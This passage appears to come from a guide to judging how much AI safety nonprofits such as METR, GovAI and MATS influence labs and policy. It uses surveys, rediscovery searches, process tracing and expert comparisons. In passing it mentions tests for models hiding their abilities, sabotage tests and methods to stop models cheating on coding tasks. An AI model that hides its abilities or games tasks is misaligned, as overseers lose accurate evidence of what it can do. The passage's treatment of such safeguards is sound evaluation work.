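Some of the writers also work for the organisations they cite. Murray was one of the three chapter leads and appears to be the M. Murray who co-wrote six of the works first cited in the section. Outside reviewers read the drafts, but the assessor should still label such references as self-citations, as with academic papers.

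### How company safety frameworks reached the law

The approach that METR says it prototyped, scaling safeguards to a model's measured capabilities, has moved from voluntary company policies into law.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR publishes a general account of such policies a week later |
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 developers sign voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks |
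| 2025 | Twelve companies publish or update frameworks |
| 2025 | The EU publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and California adopts SB 53 |
| 2026 | Illinois legislators pass SB 315, which provides for audits of whether companies follow their frameworks |

Anthropic published its policy first, but in announcing it, Anthropic credited METR with originating the broader approach and inspiring the policy. This acknowledgement is much stronger evidence than METR's own claim, though it still comes from a participant that had worked closely with METR. Drafts and correspondence from before September 2023 would show which parts came from METR and which Anthropic's staff had already planned.

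Influence on the other companies is harder to trace. Their frameworks have a similar structure, but the companies could have copied Anthropic's, followed METR's advice or responded to governments. Governments were also asking for frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit, so a company that published one afterwards may have been keeping a promise it made there.

Other people argued for the same idea. The Safety Report's section on risk management cites a 2024 *Science* article by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others when it introduces "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a specified step if a model reaches a given capability. Its definition of the term cites a paper that Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment. GovAI researchers published work on risk thresholds and advised companies on their frameworks. An expert group convened by California's governor published a report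 on frontier AI policy in 2025, before SB 53 became law.

The EU code and SB 53 also create different obligations. The code is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. It gives them a way to show they comply with the binding EU AI Act. For developers of the most advanced models, the code covers evaluations, risk mitigation, security and serious incident reporting. SB 53 is a law that sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports.

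Requiring a company to publish a framework is weaker than requiring the framework to be good. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* compares two bills from 2026 that differ on this point. Under Illinois's SB 315, auditors check whether a company is following its own framework. A draft federal bill would also have had them judge whether the company's measures were adequate against catastrophic risks. A company held only to its own framework can still choose lenient thresholds, so METR's approach could have little effect even if the law requires frameworks.

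The evidence therefore supports a fairly strong claim about METR's influence on Anthropic's first policy, and a weaker one about the industry as a whole. The public record summarised here shows that the idea spread to the EU code and SB 53, but not that METR's involvement shaped either text. METR's assistance to the European AI Office is worth following up by asking officials what METR advised and comparing that advice with successive drafts of the code. The assessor should also ask the sponsors of SB 53 where they found the idea, and interview people with no stake in METR's reputation.

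This case also shows why citations can badly understate policy influence. METR's 2023 account is a web page of advice, and an academic writing about safety frameworks today may cite Anthropic's policy or SB 53 instead. Bengio and colleagues cite METR three times in the section on risk management, but never on the origin of the frameworks. Someone counting only those references would see METR as a commentator on company policies and miss its part in starting them.

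### Claims in a nonprofit's annual report

Nonprofits usually describe their policy influence by listing what their staff did. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) is a good example because it names roles and institutions that outsiders can check. GovAI works mainly on AI governance, but alignment nonprofits make similar claims.

| What GovAI reports | What would confirm it | What would show that it changed something |
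|---|---|---|
| Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in drawing up the EU code | The European Commission's list of chairs and vice-chairs | Drafts from before and after his proposals, with another drafter's account |
| Staff gave companies feedback on their safety frameworks | Acknowledgements or confirmation from the companies | GovAI's comments, set beside the draft and the published framework |
| Staff gave expert opinions on the scope of the EU AI Act | Records from the Commission's Joint Research Centre | Official guidance that adopts a distinctive argument from them |
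| Staff went on secondment to a UK government department and the OECD | Confirmation from the host | A document the person worked on, and a manager's account of their part in it |

The first row contains the strongest claim, since a vice-chair has far more opportunity to shape a text than a workshop attendee. It should also be easy to confirm. But a vice-chair has to reconcile many people's proposals, so a clause they presented may have come from a company or a government.

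In its account of policy engagement, GovAI says that its staff "provided feedback", offered opinions and hosted events, but it does not name a decision that changed as a result. This may be due to modesty or confidentiality, since officials and companies often don't want to reveal whose advice they took. Either way, a funder can't infer influence from the number of activities listed. GovAI also says that companies and government bodies increasingly asked for its input. Those requests would be worth documenting, because an official who asks for advice already thinks it might be useful, whereas a nonprofit can organise an event whether or not officials want one.

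Interviews need care because the same experts often hold several posts. Anderljung helped draft the EU code, informally reviewed the 2026 Safety Report and, as Transformer reported, joined the scientific panel that supports enforcement of the EU AI Act. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and sits on the same panel. Five interviews within such a group may amount to one shared account. It helps to also interview a civil servant who handled the drafts and someone who opposed the clause. An opponent has little reason to flatter the nonprofit and may remember clearly who pushed for the clause.

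## Estimating what would have happened without the research

Adoption alone does not show that research had a counterfactual effect, because someone else may have been close to the same result. For example, a nonprofit might publish a test in March that detects whether a model is hiding its abilities, and a frontier lab might report in a September system card that it ran the test before releasing a model. The system card would not show whether the lab's engineers were a month away from finishing their own version or whether nobody would have built one for two years.

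An assessor can estimate what would have happened without the research by asking the people who used it, looking for others who made the same discovery, tracing how a lab came to adopt it, or having experts compare it with other research. These methods fail in different ways, so it is worth using at least two.

### Asking the people who used the research

In *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked research executives at 76 major American firms to estimate how many of the products and processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 had depended on academic research from the 15 years before their introduction. The firms belonged to seven manufacturing industries and made about a third of those industries' sales.

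| Role of recent academic research | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Without it, the firm would have needed at least a year longer | 11% | 9% |
| It gave very substantial help, but the firm could have managed without it | 8% | 6% |

The share of products in the first row ranged from 1 per cent in oil to 27 per cent in drugs. The firms thought the innovations in that row would have been delayed by an average of at least nine years. Mansfield acknowledged that industrial or government researchers might have produced the same findings, although the firms considered this extremely unlikely.

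Later surveys gave similar results. In an update under the same title, Mansfield (1998) reported very similar overall figures from 77 firms for 1986 to 1994. Beise and Stahl (1998), in *Public Research and Industrial Innovations in Germany*, put the question to about 2,300 German companies. Fewer than a tenth of the innovating firms had introduced something they would not have developed without public research, and these products made up about 5 per cent of new-product sales.

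The nine-year delay probably doesn't apply to AI safety. Mansfield attributed much of it to weak incentives, because industrial researchers often saw no direct use for the kind of work academics did, or no way for their firm to keep the benefits. Frontier labs employ their own safety researchers, who often study the same problems as the nonprofits, so a delay of months seems more likely. It may be longer for work that a lab has reason to avoid, such as a test that could embarrass it or hold up a release.

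Companies also use outside research in ways that a simple question about influence would miss. *Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) analysed the Carnegie Mellon Survey, which asked managers of American industrial laboratories in 1994 how they used research from universities and government. The survey received 1,267 responses from 34 groups of industries, according to *Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D* (Walsh, 2001). Walsh reported that 29 per cent of American manufacturing used university findings, 22 per cent used new instruments and techniques, and 8 per cent used prototypes.

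Projects seldom began with public research. According to INFORMS's *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002), 90 per cent of respondents listed customers as a source of new projects and 74 per cent listed their own manufacturing operations. But public research helped companies finish existing projects about as much as it helped them start new ones. An assessor who asks only where the idea for a project came from would therefore miss a lot of its influence. Publications were the most important channel, followed by informal contact with academics, conferences and consulting. Patents and licences came last, except in the drug industry.

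Managers' answers can also reveal what written records leave out. *Lens or Prism?* (Roach and Cohen, 2012) compared 676 laboratories' answers to the same survey with their patents. Patent citations reflected what companies learned from published research but missed what they learned through consulting and joint projects. The citations also only partly reflected the use of research to solve technical problems, and firms added some of them for legal reasons. The influence of a nonprofit that advises a lab in private would probably be similarly hard to find in written records.

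For lab safety teams, the assessor could choose one recent model and ask these questions in an interview:

1. Which methods, tests and tools from outside the company did your team use on this model?
2. When did you first consider each one, and how did you hear of it?
3. Did it start a piece of work, or help you finish one?
4. What would you have done without it, and how many months later?
5. Was anyone at the company already working on something similar?
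6. Who else could tell me about this?

The assessor should leave the nonprofit's name out of the early questions, since people tend to be polite about an organisation they know is under review. Two people from the same team should answer separately. The assessor should also ask about university and in-house methods, to have a comparison for the nonprofit's results. With only a few labs to interview, the assessor should report counts rather than percentages.

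Engineers' answers about what would have happened without the research may be wrong even when they are careful. Engineers may underrate an outside idea that they have since rebuilt themselves, or overrate a friend's idea. They may not know that another company was about to publish the same thing. People are bad at imagining how they would have solved a problem that somebody else solved for them.

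### Asking the researchers themselves

Fellowship programmes ask their alumni a similar question. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten per cent said MATS had sped up publication by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months.

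The 78 per cent is hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" with "probably", and someone who thinks there is a one in five chance could choose "possibly". The answers about time are more useful. If 24 per cent of respondents published sooner, the share among all alumni is between 11 per cent (if no non-respondents did) and 65 per cent (if all of them did). The true share is probably nearer the lower figure, because people who gained a lot from a programme have more reason to answer its survey.

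MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Its published analysis doesn't report what share of respondents published faster because of the program, so the two surveys can't show whether this effect has grown. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents chose research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and advises treating the survey as evidence about the upper bound of its impact.

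Selection is a further problem, because a programme that picks promising people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. She audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group.

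Researchers could estimate a fellowship programme's effect by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. If the admission score is a noisy measure near the cutoff, the two groups should be about equally able, and a gap in their later careers would be due mainly to the programme. Most of the data already exist, since programmes keep application scores and anyone can look up jobs and publications. Cohorts are small, so several programmes would probably have to pool their results. The comparison also would not measure the effect on the strongest fellows well, because they were never near the cutoff, and they may produce most of the important research.

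In reply to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, rather than to reach people who would never have entered the field. That is a reasonable aim, and a near-miss comparison could test it by measuring how long each group took to find a first safety job. Evidence of this kind should estimate the time saved, as one answer in the 2024 survey did. The founder of Timaeus, a research organisation, wrote that something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had sped it up by more than a year.

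### Looking for the same discovery elsewhere

If two groups reach the same result independently, neither was essential to it. Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection without Charles Darwin's help, so biologists would probably have had the theory by 1858 even without Darwin.

The assessor can check whether others had the same idea independently by searching papers, posts, talks and public code for it under any name and comparing the earliest dates. Lab staff can say whether they had an unpublished version. Concurrent papers, such as the two on inoculation prompting, are a strong sign that other researchers could have found the idea. But groups that talked to each other or started from the same earlier finding are not fully independent, and without that finding both might have reached the idea much later.

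Repeating the search for several similar methods gives an estimate of the usual wait. Suppose an assessor follows ten of them for up to two years after publication. Other groups independently rediscover six, after an average of eight months, and nobody rediscovers the other four. It would be a mistake to report a wait of eight months, because that ignores the four hardest cases. If rediscovery is equally likely in every month, the estimate is:

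average wait = total months of waiting / number of rediscoveries = (6 × 8 + 4 × 24) / 6 = 24 months

Even this estimate may be too long. Once a method is public, other researchers have little reason to invent it, and those who were halfway there may give up and cite it, so a search of the published record will miss them. The estimate could also be too short, because some apparent rediscoveries may come from people who heard about the original and forgot where.

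### Tracing how the lab came to adopt it

Process tracing examines the evidence in a single case. The assessor writes down what must be true if the research caused the lab to adopt the method, and what would be hard to explain if it did not. Researchers call the first check a hoop test, which the claim must pass to remain viable, and the second a smoking-gun test.

In the invented case, a hoop test is whether the lab's staff could have known of the nonprofit's work before they first used the method. If they were already using it in January, the March paper can't be the source, though an earlier draft or a conversation might be. Passing the test proves little, because most rival explanations fit the same dates. A smoking gun would be an arbitrary detail that appears in both versions of the method. If the nonprofit's script flags a model when its score falls by 17 per cent, and the lab's code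 uses the same threshold, coincidence is unlikely.

Bayes' rule shows how far each check should move the assessor's opinion:

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the research was the cause | Chance if it was not | Probability that the research was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | | | 30% |
| First use came after publication | 100% | 60% | 42% |
| Then: the odd threshold is in the lab's code | 40% | 4% | 88% |
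| Or: the threshold is not there | 60% | 96% | 31% |

Finding the threshold would nearly settle the question, but not finding it would lower the probability only from 42 to 31 per cent, because engineers often change such details. The percentages are judgements, so two people should choose them separately before seeing the evidence. Otherwise they could easily decide afterwards that the theory predicted whatever they found.

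The main practical weakness of process tracing is that the best evidence is in internal messages, code and meeting notes, which labs seldom share. Even with better access, process tracing can show that the lab got the method from the nonprofit's paper, but not how much later the lab would have got it another way. The assessor still needs to estimate that delay.

### Asking experts to compare works

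Experts can judge research that leaves few records, but they may disagree enormously. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere recruited six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 works, which ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two works at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

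The researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed about the size of the gaps. One researcher's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 126,000 between the highest-valued and lowest-valued works. Another's spanned 12.6, a factor of about four trillion. The average span was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. One judged a work to be twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. Together these ratios make the first work 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when the app showed those two together, the researcher answered 33. Another researcher, who took particular care to be consistent, gave one pair a ratio of 10 when comparing them directly, but a ratio of 50,000 through intermediate comparisons. Sempere combined such conflicting estimates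 with a geometric mean, so that 60, 20 and 25 become (60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3), or about 31. This gives a single estimate but doesn't make the underlying judgements better informed.

The exercise was an unusually hard test because the works had little in common and some participants were unsure whether "value" meant a work's total value or only the difference it made. The researcher with the widest range of estimates defended it in the comments, saying that a stub on a wiki might have 100,000 times fewer readers than a famous book, concern a subject 1,000 times less important and contain 1,000 times fewer new ideas. Together, these differences already span 11 orders of magnitude. Ten papers from one nonprofit would differ much less. But another participant, Linch Zhang, said he had very little intuition for the counterfactual impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because so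 much depends on whether a few specific events followed.

Assessors would therefore do better to give experts a file of dates and evidence about each paper and ask a narrower question, such as how many months later the lab would have had an equally good method without the paper. Sempere suggests that participants estimate alone, then revise their answers until they are consistent, before discussing them. The experts should not work with the nonprofit, which rules out many of the best-informed people in such a small field. Their rankings can still help an assessor decide which papers are worth process tracing.

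### Calculating the delay avoided

The assessor can now combine the evidence on cause with the evidence on delay:

expected delay avoided = *p* × *m*

Here *p* is the probability that the research caused the lab to adopt the method, and *m* is how many months later the lab would have had something equally good without the research. In the invented case, the lab refuses to show its code, so the best estimate of *p* stays at 42 per cent, with a plausible range of 25 to 70 per cent. The lab's staff think they would have needed another two to nine months, and the middle of that range, taken as the geometric mean, is about 4.2.

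| | *p* | *m* | Delay avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at their lowest | 0.25 | 2 months | 0.5 months |
| Central estimate | 0.42 | 4.2 months | 1.8 months |
| Both at their highest | 0.70 | 9 months | 6.3 months |

The two figures are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, and each range is a 90 per cent range that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for their product is about 0.7 to 4.4 months.

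The central estimate of seven or eight weeks saved is an average of two very different possibilities. There is a 58 per cent chance that the research was not the cause and the lab would have lost no time without it, and a 42 per cent chance that it saved the lab about four months. The verdict should include both possibilities so that readers don't mistake the average for a certain saving.

The estimate also depends on whose estimate of the delay the assessor uses. If the assessor uses the 24-month wait from the search for rediscoveries, the delay avoided would be 0.42 × 24, or about ten months. The staff may know about unpublished work that the search missed, or may overrate how quickly they would have solved the problem. Mansfield, who faced the same difficulty, cut the firms' figure of nine years to eight to be cautious, also tried three, and found that his results changed relatively little.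 Here the result changes more than fivefold, so the assessor should report both figures and explain the disagreement.

The benefit depends on the number of months gained, what the lab released in that time, and how many problems the test catches. If several labs adopted the method, each needs its own calculation, since some may have been closer to inventing it than others.

### When adoption might do harm

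So far, earlier adoption has counted as a success, but some critics think labs' use of safety research can itself do harm. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which brings in money to build more powerful models. In the replies to Thomas-Walters, Kidd pointed to serious disagreement over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for safety.

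The worry extends to the labs' existence. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes one person's view that alignment ideas and the communities around them played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so affected how soon advanced AI would arrive. That person would have preferred a world without the three companies, but was quite uncertain about this. The view is only indirect evidence about the adoption of a particular method, since founding a company is a much bigger event than using a test someone else developed.

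Adoption may also make a lab more credible. A company can point to a respected nonprofit's evaluation to reassure customers and governments, even if the evaluator had little time or access. If only careful labs adopt costly safeguards, they may fall behind the others.

Nonprofit research plausibly hasn't sped up labs by much, because they have strong commercial reasons to invent anything that improves their products. But the same argument weakens the nonprofit's claim to have done good, since a lab that would soon have found a method anyway gained little safety from it. A better response to the concern about speeding up labs is that the effect depends on the method. A test for sabotage gives a lab little help in building a more capable model, whereas a training method that stops a model from cheating on coding tasks helps both the public and paying customers. Evaluators can reduce the danger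 to their credibility by stating what they could not examine and keeping the right to publish bad results. Rules that bind every lab would deal with the problem of careful labs falling behind.

The objection seems strongest for training methods that make models more useful and weakest for tests that can only reveal problems. The assessor can account for it by doing the delay calculation twice, once for the safeguard and once for any gain in capability. If a method brought a safeguard forward by two months and a more capable model forward by two weeks, the assessor should report both. Citation counts and interviews can't settle how much weight each deserves, because that depends on the reader's views about AI risk.

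### Writing the verdict

The verdict should show each measure separately, with the assessor's confidence in it and the reason. For the invented case, it might look like this:

| Question | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did academics notice it? | 40 citations, of which two readers judged seven to be real uses | High: they read all 40 papers |
| Does a frontier lab use it? | One lab ran it before releasing two models | Fairly high, but it rests on the lab's word |
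| Did the research cause the adoption? | 42 per cent, with a range of 25 to 70 | Low: no access to the lab's code |
| How much delay did it avoid? | About 1.8 months by the staff's estimate, or ten by the rate of rediscovery | Low: the two methods disagree |
| Did it do any harm? | Two engineers knew of no gain in capability | Low: both work for the lab |

Combining these rows into one score would hide the most useful information. A nonprofit that scored 90 for citations and 10 for adoption would have the same average as one that scored 10 and 90, though a funder might want to support only one of them. The weights would also be arbitrary, and changing them slightly could reverse a ranking.

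People also tend to drop the caveats when they cite a single number. Mansfield used his survey to estimate, very tentatively, that academic research returned 28 per cent a year to society. Webre (1993), in *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return*, written for the Congressional Budget Office, recounts how the Bush administration used the figure to help justify a $1 billion increase in funding for basic research. But the figure was an average for all academic research, and Mansfield had said that it did not give the return on an extra dollar. Similarly, a nonprofit's past papers may have been excellent value while its next grant would pay for much weaker projects, so evaluators should not assume that new money will earn the same return as past funding.

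Funders should also expect organisations to optimise for any measure that affects their income, which makes the measure less reliable (Goodhart's law). If grants depend on citations, groups will have reason to split one finding into three papers and add well-known co-authors. An evaluator whose grants depend on mentions in system cards may soften its criticism to keep a lab's goodwill, which would make its work less useful even though it looked more influential.

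Funders can make it harder for research groups to overstate their influence by having outsiders choose which papers to examine, picking some at random, and asking about failed projects. They can also avoid setting grants by formula. A group that honestly reports that a lab would have found its method within a month should not lose its grant to a group that never investigated what would have happened without its work.
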